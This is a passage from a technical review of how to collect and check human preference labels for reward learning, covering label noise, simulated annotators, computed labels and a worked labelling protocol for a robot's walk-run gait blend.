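Rajaram and colleagues' method was more robust to flipped preferences. It pools all the clips that people preferred and rewards new behaviour for resembling them. But if annotators keep rejecting blends because they look odd, the pool will contain few blends, and the method will reward the agent for avoiding them.

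Real annotators may make fairly few mistakes. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that 5 to 10% of people's labels on video games were wrong. Simulated mistakes at those rates made little difference in most games but did serious harm in one, Montezuma's Revenge.

#### Errors on close pairs

In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared errors spread evenly over all pairs of clips with errors concentrated on particular kinds of pairs. A program that knew the true reward labelled the pairs, and the researchers reversed some of its answers. The table gives the agents' average final scores over five runs when 30% of the answers were wrong.

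| Which answers were wrong | Two-legged walker | Running cheetah | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any, at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Mostly pairs with similar movements | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Pairs that the reward model scored closest | 498 | 182 | 195 |

Errors on close pairs did more harm than random errors for the cheetah and the four-legged robot, but not for the walker. Scores had standard deviations of roughly 80 to 230 between runs, so most of these differences are uncertain. The clearest difference is the cheetah's drop from 473 to 182.

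In another of their experiments, by contrast, random errors did more harm than a model's errors. A small vision-language model compared images of a pole balancing on a cart and got 46% of the labels wrong. The agent trained on its labels scored −201, while one trained on labels with the same share of random errors scored −2,237. The vision-language model made most of its mistakes on pairs of similar images, so the reward model could still learn from the pairs that were easy to judge.

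The difference may be partly due to how the researchers chose which labels to make wrong. In the last row of the table, they reversed the label on every one of the closest-scoring pairs, whereas a person who can't choose between two gaits will guess and be right about half the time. Wu's experiments have the same limitation. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Both studies show the effect of consistently wrong labels on close pairs, not the effect of unsure annotators.

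Consistent errors on close pairs are quite plausible for in-between behaviours, though. If people's dislike of the blend lowers their rating of it by 0.8 points, the majority will choose wrongly only when the blend's true advantage is less than 0.8 points. Most people would then choose the walk, which is only slightly worse than the blend, but they would still choose the blend over a gait that is two points worse.

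Software can't reliably find the wrong labels on close pairs either. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, calculate the lowest possible chance of misjudging whether a single label has been flipped, if flipped and correct labels are equally likely:

1 / (1 + exp(size of the gap))

The chance of voting for the worse gait is 5% when the scores differ by three points, 27% when they differ by one point and 38% when they differ by half a point, even for someone who knows the true scores. A vote for the worse of two nearly equal gaits could therefore easily be honest.

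Luo and colleagues' method first fits a model to all the labels, then gives less weight to labels that strongly contradict that fit, and can even reverse them. In tests on a language model with 10 to 30% of the labels flipped, performance didn't fall as the flip rate rose. Their guarantee depends on the first fit pointing in the right direction. If most annotators strongly dislike a blend, the first fit will score it too low, and the method may then discount or reverse the labels of the minority who judged it fairly.

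#### Consistent bias

The best evidence on consistent bias comes from language models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters favour answers that agree with the user, a reward model trained on unlimited data would favour them too, so the bias can't be the result of having too few labels.

Training can also amplify a bias in the labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that a slight preference for longer answers becomes much stronger after training. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested several such biases and found that the biased features correlated at 0.36 with the trained models' preferences but at −0.12 with people's. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations.

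Removing a bias from a reward model can also remove valid preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people wanted a longer answer. Similarly, an engineer who trained a reward model to ignore whether a gait is a blend could lose annotators' valid complaints about blends that stumble.

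A more selective remedy is to restrict what the reward model can learn. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds a reward from separate scores for named behaviours. The fitted reward gave flattery a positive weight, even though the guidelines behind the labels discouraged it, so the researchers also trained a version in which undesirable behaviours couldn't have positive weights. This works when engineers know in advance whether a behaviour should raise or lower the reward. They don't know this for a blend, which is why they asked people.

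### Simulated annotators

Many studies of label noise use a program in place of people. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a widely used set of simulated annotators, all of which start from the task's true reward.

| Simulated annotator | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Chooses the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule |
| Mistake | Gives the oracle's answer, but reverses it 10% of the time |
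| Skip | Gives no answer if neither clip earns enough reward |
| Equal | Gives each clip half a vote if their totals are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip |

The myopic annotator gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so a stumble ten steps before the end counts about 35% as much as one at the end.

Lee and colleagues tested two training methods on four simulated tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal annotators, but often did poorly with the two annotators that can give wrong answers. On a four-legged walking task, the skip and equal annotators produced better agents than the oracle, so forcing a choice on every pair can produce a worse agent even when every answer is correct.

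Researchers still use these annotators. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied five kinds of B-Pref noise to simulated users' labels. The noise changed 16% of the labels in one condition and 28% in another. They left real human preferences to future work. Kim and Choi also used B-Pref noise, in simulations of users who prefer different running styles.

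*Preference Transformer* reports that older methods did better with simulated annotators than with real people on some easy tasks, and warns that tests with simulated annotators can be misleading.

The gap is probably wider for in-between behaviours, because B-Pref's annotators respond only to reward. The skip annotator rejects pairs in which both clips earn low reward, but it will label a high-reward clip that a person couldn't make sense of. The equal annotator rates two gaits as equal when they earn similar rewards, whether or not they look alike. None of the annotators exaggerates differences across a category boundary, marks down a gait because it is hard to name, or changes its answer after watching a hundred runs.

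No rate of label flipping can reproduce the effect of a shared dislike of blends. With a true gap of half a point, 62% of annotators choose the run over the blend. Flips can lower that share to as little as 38%, but they can't raise it to the 79% that the dislike produces. Li and colleagues' more realistic errors don't solve this, because they still flip labels and treat the two clips in a pair alike.

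Researchers could also subtract an "oddness" penalty of, say, 0.8 points from each blend's score before the simulated annotator compares the clips, then check whether a training method still finds the blend when it is the best gait. They would need experiments with real annotators to know what size of penalty is realistic.

### Giving a blend a label without asking anyone

If people's judgments of blends are unreliable, an engineer could calculate the labels instead. The simplest rule gives a blend the weighted average of its endpoints' scores, so a gait halfway between a walk scored 0 and a run scored 1 gets 0.5. Annotators then judge only the walk and the run, which they know well.

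*Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) uses a different kind of computed label to train robots. The method starts with two recorded movements, one better than the other. A program draws a smooth curve from a point on the worse path back to the better path, then follows the better path from there. Training treats this constructed movement as preferable to continuing along the worse path, without anyone having to judge it.

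That label assumes that returning to the better path is worthwhile and that the connecting curve is safe. If a glass stands between the two paths, the program could label a movement that knocks it over as the better one.

The averaging rule assumes that value changes evenly with the mixing weight, but a partial answer to a dangerous request can deserve a far higher reward than either a refusal or a full answer. The rule is safer for blends of two similar walks than for blends of movements that work in different ways.

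A rough calculation shows when a computed label is better. Let c be the difference between the blend's true value and the average of its endpoints, and b the size of annotators' shared bias. Suppose n annotators compare the blend with a gait whose score is already known, and their votes are split fairly evenly. The average squared errors are then about

computed label: c²

human labels: b² + 4/n

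The 4/n term comes from chance and shrinks as n grows, but b² stays the same. Suppose the blend is worth 0.3 points more than the average. If annotators have no bias, their labels become more accurate than the computed one after about 45 votes. If they share a 0.8-point dislike of the blend, the computed label is better however many people vote, because the annotators' squared bias (0.64) is greater than the computed label's squared error (0.09).

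In Collins and colleagues' experiments with blended photographs, only human reports adjusted for confidence outperformed computed labels. But those labels described what was in a picture, and it is easier to calculate the proportions of a mixture than to calculate how good the mixture is.

Computed labels are riskier when they come from the reward model being trained. Li and colleagues tested a method called SURF, which adds labels based on the reward model's predictions, and found that it often did worst of the four methods they compared. They suggest that SURF amplifies the annotators' errors. If a reward model wrongly scores the blend at −0.3, the labels it generates will repeat the mistake.

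An engineer can't calculate c without knowing what the blend is worth, but can look for signs that c is large. If the halfway gait falls over about as often as the average of the walk and the run, and uses about as much energy, the averaging rule is a reasonable guess. If it falls over ten times as often as that average, the engineer should not use the averaging rule, and annotators who mark the gait down may be right.

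## Collecting and checking labels on generated behaviours

Engineers can prevent some bad labels on blends by preparing the clips and the question carefully, and can find others by repeating the question under different conditions. Each step catches only some faults. For example, showing a query twice can reveal that annotators are guessing, but annotators who dislike the look of blends will mark them down both times.

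### Preparing the clips

The easiest step is to show each generated clip to a few people who won't be labelling and ask what they see, much as Wei and colleagues screened out unrecognisable digits. For gaits, an open question works better than "is this a walk or a run?" because viewers can then report something else, such as a limp.

Screening clips for recognisability doesn't show whether they are accurate. Viewers may all recognise a run without noticing that the animation has smoothed over a stumble. Strict screening can also remove gaits that the robot can perform but viewers can't make sense of. The agent may still adopt such a gait, so the engineer should show it more clearly instead of leaving it unlabelled.

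Annotators also need to know whether to judge the behaviour or the clip. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* (2024) describes a study in which annotators chose the best of four computer-generated clips of a moving person. They had instructions to reject clips with faults such as jitter, sliding feet and distorted limbs. Those instructions are right when the animation is the product, but an engineer training a robot may need the opposite: "Ignore any sliding of the feet, which is a fault in the video. Which robot would you rather have carry a parcel across the room?" The engineer can only write this after checking that the robot's feet don't really slide.

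Ten people in the study judged the same 312 sets of clips, and all ten made the same choice for 82% of them. This suggests that they understood the instructions the same way, but it doesn't rule out a shared bias. An expert also checked a tenth of each batch of labels, and annotators had to redo any batch that matched the expert's choices less than 90% of the time. This catches careless work, but with blends it would also carry any prejudice the expert had into the labels.

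### Training people to fit the model

Engineers can also train annotators to answer as the reward model assumes they will. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a game in which a delivery vehicle drives around a grid. Each move on an ordinary road loses a point, collecting a coin earns one, reaching the destination earns 50 and hitting a sheep loses 50. The researchers taught all participants these scores, then asked them to compare short clips of driving.

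People can reasonably compare such clips in different ways. Suppose one vehicle picks up two coins in three moves while driving away from the destination, and another makes three moves straight towards it. The first earns −1 and the second −3. Someone who adds up the points in each clip, which is the usual assumption in reward modelling, will prefer the first, but someone who judges how far each vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, called regret, will prefer the second.

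The researchers taught ten people to add up points and another ten to calculate regret. Each group's choices then fitted the method it had learned significantly better than an untrained group's choices did (p < 0.01). When people learned a method in one game and then judged clips from another, only the training in adding up points had a significant effect. The researchers suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out.

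Changing only the question had a smaller effect. The untrained comparison group answered "Which path do you prefer?" With nine people per group, asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead moved choices significantly towards adding up points (p < 0.05), while asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" moved them only slightly towards regret. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, another wording had a significant but unintended effect. The researchers removed 33 of the 60 people in the main wording experiment for failing checks of understanding or attention, so the results describe people who followed the game well.

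It is debatable whether these methods measure preferences or shape them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed how people expressed their preferences, not what people valued. That is fair for this game, because the researchers had given everyone a table of scores that told them what to value. Annotators comparing gaits have no such table. Someone may choose the blend when asked which robot got further, and the walk when asked which robot they would trust with a tray of glasses. Both answers can be valid, so the engineer has to choose the question that matches the robot's purpose.

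Rewording the question therefore shapes the answers, which is acceptable if the engineer knows what the robot is for. Training annotators is riskier, because if the practice examples show blends marked down as unnatural, annotators will learn to mark them down, and their labels will measure how well they learned to do so. A good fit to the Bradley-Terry rule would then be no evidence that the labels are valid, because the training was designed to produce that fit. Leaving blends out of the practice examples would reduce this risk.

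### "Equal", "cannot tell" and "both bad"

The engineer also has to decide which answers to offer. "Equal" is evidence that the two scores are close, and "both bad" is evidence that both are low. "Cannot tell" is evidence of a problem with the clips or the question.

Many studies use a single "tie" option for different judgments. In *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), annotators could choose "tie" whether two images matched a description equally well or equally badly. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that, in votes comparing language models, the difficulty and subjectivity of the user's request predicted draws better than the closeness of the models' ratings did. A tie is therefore weak evidence that two outputs are equally good.

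Other studies offer separate answers but then discard them. In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) collected comparisons of possible paths for a mobile robot. For each of 187,920 camera images from recorded journeys, they generated three alternatives to the path the robot had taken. Two were rotated copies of it, and the third usually went towards whichever side an annotator favoured. Annotators compared the paths in pairs and chose the safer or more appropriate one. They could also answer "both bad" or "no preference", but the researchers left these answers out when training the reward model.

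The remaining labels were still useful. Four-legged robots trained with the reward model reached their goals 36 percentage points more often, on average, than robots trained to copy the recorded journeys. We can't tell how much information the researchers discarded, because they don't report how many answers were "both bad", and their total of 1,127,520 comparisons is just six pairs for every image.

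In an invented example, annotators compare two robot paths, A and B. In an open hall, 60% choose A, 30% choose B and 10% answer "both bad". In a corridor blocked by a trolley, the shares are 20%, 10% and 70%. If the engineer drops the "both bad" answers, A gets two-thirds of the votes in both places, and the Bradley-Terry rule gives the same gap of 0.69 points between A and B. The robot therefore could not learn from the remaining labels to stop and wait in the corridor.

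One training method in *CHOP* could make this worse because it trains the robot to copy the path that wins the most comparisons for each image. If annotators answer "both bad" for every pair, all four paths tie with no wins. Under the published tie-breaking rule, the robot would copy the path generated from the annotator's preferred direction, even though annotators had rejected that path.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, keep these answers by treating "reject everything" as another option, with a fixed score of zero. The score of a path is then

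ln(share choosing the path / share rejecting everything)

Path A scores ln(60/10), or 1.8, in the hall, and ln(20/70), or −1.3, in the corridor. A and B differ by 0.69 in both places, but both score below zero in the corridor, which means neither path is acceptable there. In a test on film-review text, using scores like these to withhold poor answers cut bad answers by 70%.

However, people's idea of "bad" can change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. For pairs of models that had not changed, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. Annotators who watch robots improve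 might likewise start to reject gaits they used to accept.

An engineer can check for change over time by including the same few reference pairs in every session. In the Arena data, estimating the change from other models' pairs and correcting for it cut the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

Offering "both bad" as an alternative to choosing also loses information, because an annotator who picks it doesn't record which behaviour is worse. Asking for a choice every time, and separately asking whether each behaviour is acceptable, would record both judgements. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes a model that fits one score to both kinds of answer and allows one kind to be noisier than the other.

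### Reasons and response times

Annotators can also give a reason for each choice. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, collected labels on 350 pairs of simulated off-road journeys, with reason tags such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" and "smoothness". Their reward model learned to predict the tags as well as the choices. The table shows results for the larger of the two weights they used for the learned reward. Three people did the blind comparisons.

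| Reward model trained on | Robot reached the goal | Robot preferred in blind comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 65% | 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 68% | 67% |
| Choices, with a penalty on large or jumpy rewards | 82% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with the penalty | 73% | 80% |

People liked the robot much better when its reward model had learned from reasons as well as choices. But the penalty worked even better and needs no extra effort from annotators.

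With generated clips, annotators' reasons for their choices may be more useful for finding faults than for training. If many annotators reject a blend and tick "the video looks wrong", the engineer knows to check the animation. This only works if the list includes such a tag and annotators know why they chose, but participants in Wu's experiment often explained choices they hadn't made. Wu also cites research in which people misled about which face they had chosen carried the false preference into later choices. An annotator who wrongly blames their dislike of a blend on instability might start looking for instability in other clips. It would be safer to collect reasons from a separate group.

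Response times can indicate how strong a preference is without asking people an extra question, because people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) explains this with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until there is enough to decide, and builds up faster when the preference is strong.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times to train reward models. Some people are slower than others overall, so the method compares an annotator's times only with that person's other times. If someone chooses a run over a walk in 1.2 seconds and a blend over a different walk in 2.3 seconds, training favours a larger reward gap for the first pair. In simulations, this method matched ordinary training with 61 to 83% of the data. But the simulated response times depended only on the strength of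 the preference, apart from random noise and differences in annotators' speed, so the tests couldn't show what happens when people are slow for another reason.

People are often also slow to judge blends because they need time to recognise them. Owen and colleagues found that people took longer to classify blended faces, and the same may be true of gaits. An annotator might need four seconds to work out that a blended gait is stumbling, then reject it without hesitation. The method would treat the delay as a sign of a weak preference and learn too small a gap between the two clips. Comparing times only among queries that contain the same blend would help. Annotators could also watch both clips before the question appears, so that the recorded time covers only the choice.

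### Checking the finished labels

| Check | Fault it can reveal | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the query | Guessing and changes of mind | A bias that is present every time |
| Swap the clips' positions | A habit of choosing one side | A bias against one of the clips |
| Look for cycles | Standards that change from pair to pair | A bias that lowers one behaviour's score in every comparison |
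| Change the preceding question | Dislike caused by having to name the gait | Dislike caused by the video |
| Compare a generated clip with a recording | Dislike caused by the video | Dislike of an unfamiliar movement |

Swapping the clips' positions can correct a bias towards one side as well as reveal it. Suppose the blend deserves to score half a point higher than the walk, which should give it 62% of the votes, but annotators favour the left-hand clip by a whole point. The blend will get 82% of the votes when it is on the left and 38% when it is on the right. The average is 60%, so showing each order equally often removes most of the error.

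In a cycle, an annotator prefers the run to the blend, the blend to the walk, and the walk to the run. No set of scores fits all three choices, but a single cycle can easily happen by chance. If the three gaits' scores are spaced one point apart, the random errors assumed in the Bradley-Terry model produce a cycle 13% of the time, compared with 25% for pure guessing. If most annotators still choose in a cycle after many repeats, they are probably judging different pairs by different standards.

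Repeats, swaps and cycle tests would all miss a dislike of blends if every annotator shared it. To detect it, the engineer has to change the cause of the dislike while keeping the behaviour the same.

To test whether having to classify a gait affects how annotators judge it, half of them can name each gait before choosing, as people did in some of the face experiments, while the other half choose without naming. If the blended gait's share of the votes differs between the groups, something other than the gait is affecting the labels.

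To test whether generated video itself affects labels, annotators need to see the same behaviour in a generated clip and in a recording. Rahtz and colleagues made matching clips to illustrate their world model's predictions. They started the world model and the 3D environment from the same image, then ran the same 300 actions in both. Annotators could label pairs of clips made this way. Reddy and colleagues compared labels on synthetic clips with labels on ordinary ones, but the two sets showed different behaviour, so their experiment can't isolate the effect of the video.

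The engineer could program the robot to perform a halfway gait, film it, and make an animation from the recorded joint positions. Annotators would then compare each version with the same walk. Showing the two versions side by side would be more sensitive, but it might draw attention to small faults that annotators would otherwise ignore. If the robot can't perform the blend, the engineer could still compare a filmed walk with an animated one. That would show whether annotators dislike the animation, but not whether they dislike faults that only blending produces.

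### Dropping close pairs

Engineers sometimes discard pairs with similar scores, because labels on them are the least reliable. Luu, Ton and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Guided Preference Generation for Aligning Generative Control Policies*, do this with labels computed by a program. The program measures how far a robot arm advances through the stages of an expert's demonstration in each clip, labels the clip with more progress as preferred, and drops the pair if the difference is below a threshold. Raising the threshold made the labels more accurate but left fewer of them. The robot performed best with a threshold of 0.6, and much worse with 0.95, which left almost perfect labels but too few of them.

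Filtering out pairs with similar scores can be dangerous near a safety limit. Suppose a robot arm reaches past a person to pick up a cup. In one clip its hand passes a centimetre from the person's sleeve, and in another it hits their arm. The robot makes equal progress towards the cup in both, so the filter drops the pair, along with the label from which the robot would have learned to avoid contact. Filtering human labels by the reward model's predicted gap between the clips has the same weakness, because a model that hasn't yet learned that contact matters will predict a small gap. Engineers should keep any pair in which only one clip crosses a known safety limit, such as a maximum contact force, however close the scores are.

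Close pairs can also be useful with a different training method. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* that language models got worse with ordinary preference training on close pairs of answers, but improved when trained to imitate the preferred answer in each pair. If both behaviours in a pair are poor, a robot trained this way would learn to imitate the slightly less poor one. Recording whether each behaviour is acceptable would let engineers leave those pairs out.

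### A worked protocol for the walk-run blend

The thresholds and results in this example protocol are invented. The protocol tests a labelling procedure on one gait halfway between walking and running before an engineer uses the procedure for thousands of other walk-run queries.

1. Film the robot walking, running and performing the halfway gait, all from the same angle. Make an animation of the halfway gait from its recorded joint positions.
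2. Show the animation to 20 people who won't be labelling. Continue if at least 16 of them can describe how the robot is moving.
3. Recruit 400 annotators. Ask them to choose the robot they would rather have carry a parcel across a room, and to ignore the quality of the video.
4. Divide them at random into four groups of 100. Two groups see the filmed blend and two see the animated one. In each case, one of the two groups has to name each gait as a walk or a run before choosing.
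5. Have each annotator compare the blend with the filmed walk four times, twice in each position. Mix these queries with four comparisons of the blend and the run, four of the walk and the run, and twelve of other movements. Offer "equal" and "cannot tell" as answers, and ask separately whether each gait is acceptable.

At seven seconds per choice, the time Kazantzidis and colleagues reported, the choices would take about 19 hours of labelling in total.

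To get the blend's share of the votes against the walk, the engineer averages each annotator's four answers, then averages across annotators. "Equal" counts as half a vote for each gait, and "cannot tell" doesn't count. The decision rule is:

- If more than 20% of the answers are "cannot tell", improve the clips and start again.
- If naming the gait changes the blend's share by more than 10 percentage points, drop the naming question.
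- If the animation changes the share by more than 10 points, don't use animated clips until somebody has found and fixed the fault.
- Otherwise, use the procedure for other walk-run blends.

The 10-point limit is the 95% margin of error for a difference between two sets of 200 people, if each person counts as one vote. Suppose the blend gets these shares:

| | Filmed blend | Animated blend |
|---|---|---|
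| No naming question | 62% | 60% |
| Gait named first | 46% | 44% |

Asking people to name the gait lowers the blend's average share from 61% to 45%, so the engineer drops the naming question. Showing an animation instead of film lowers it only from 54% to 52%, so the engineer can use animated clips for other blends. The best estimate for this blend comes from the 100 people who saw the filmed version without naming the gait. The blend's share in this group is 62%, which corresponds to a gap of about half a point in its favour, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

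Repeating the query helps explain why 62% of answers favoured the blend. If annotators gave the same answer both times only 53% of the time, they probably all lean slightly towards the blend, because annotators who each chose it 62% of the time would repeat their answer at that rate (0.62² + 0.38² ≈ 0.53). If they gave the same answer 90% of the time, most of them have firm opinions and disagree with each other. The engineer should then find out what each side wants from the robot before pooling their votes.

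With 400 people, the animation test could have missed a real loss of up to 12 percentage points, or about half a point of reward. Halving the margin of error would take 1,600 people. A cheaper precaution is to distrust the reward model whenever two gaits score within half a point of each other, and to film whichever blend the trained robot uses so that people can judge it again.
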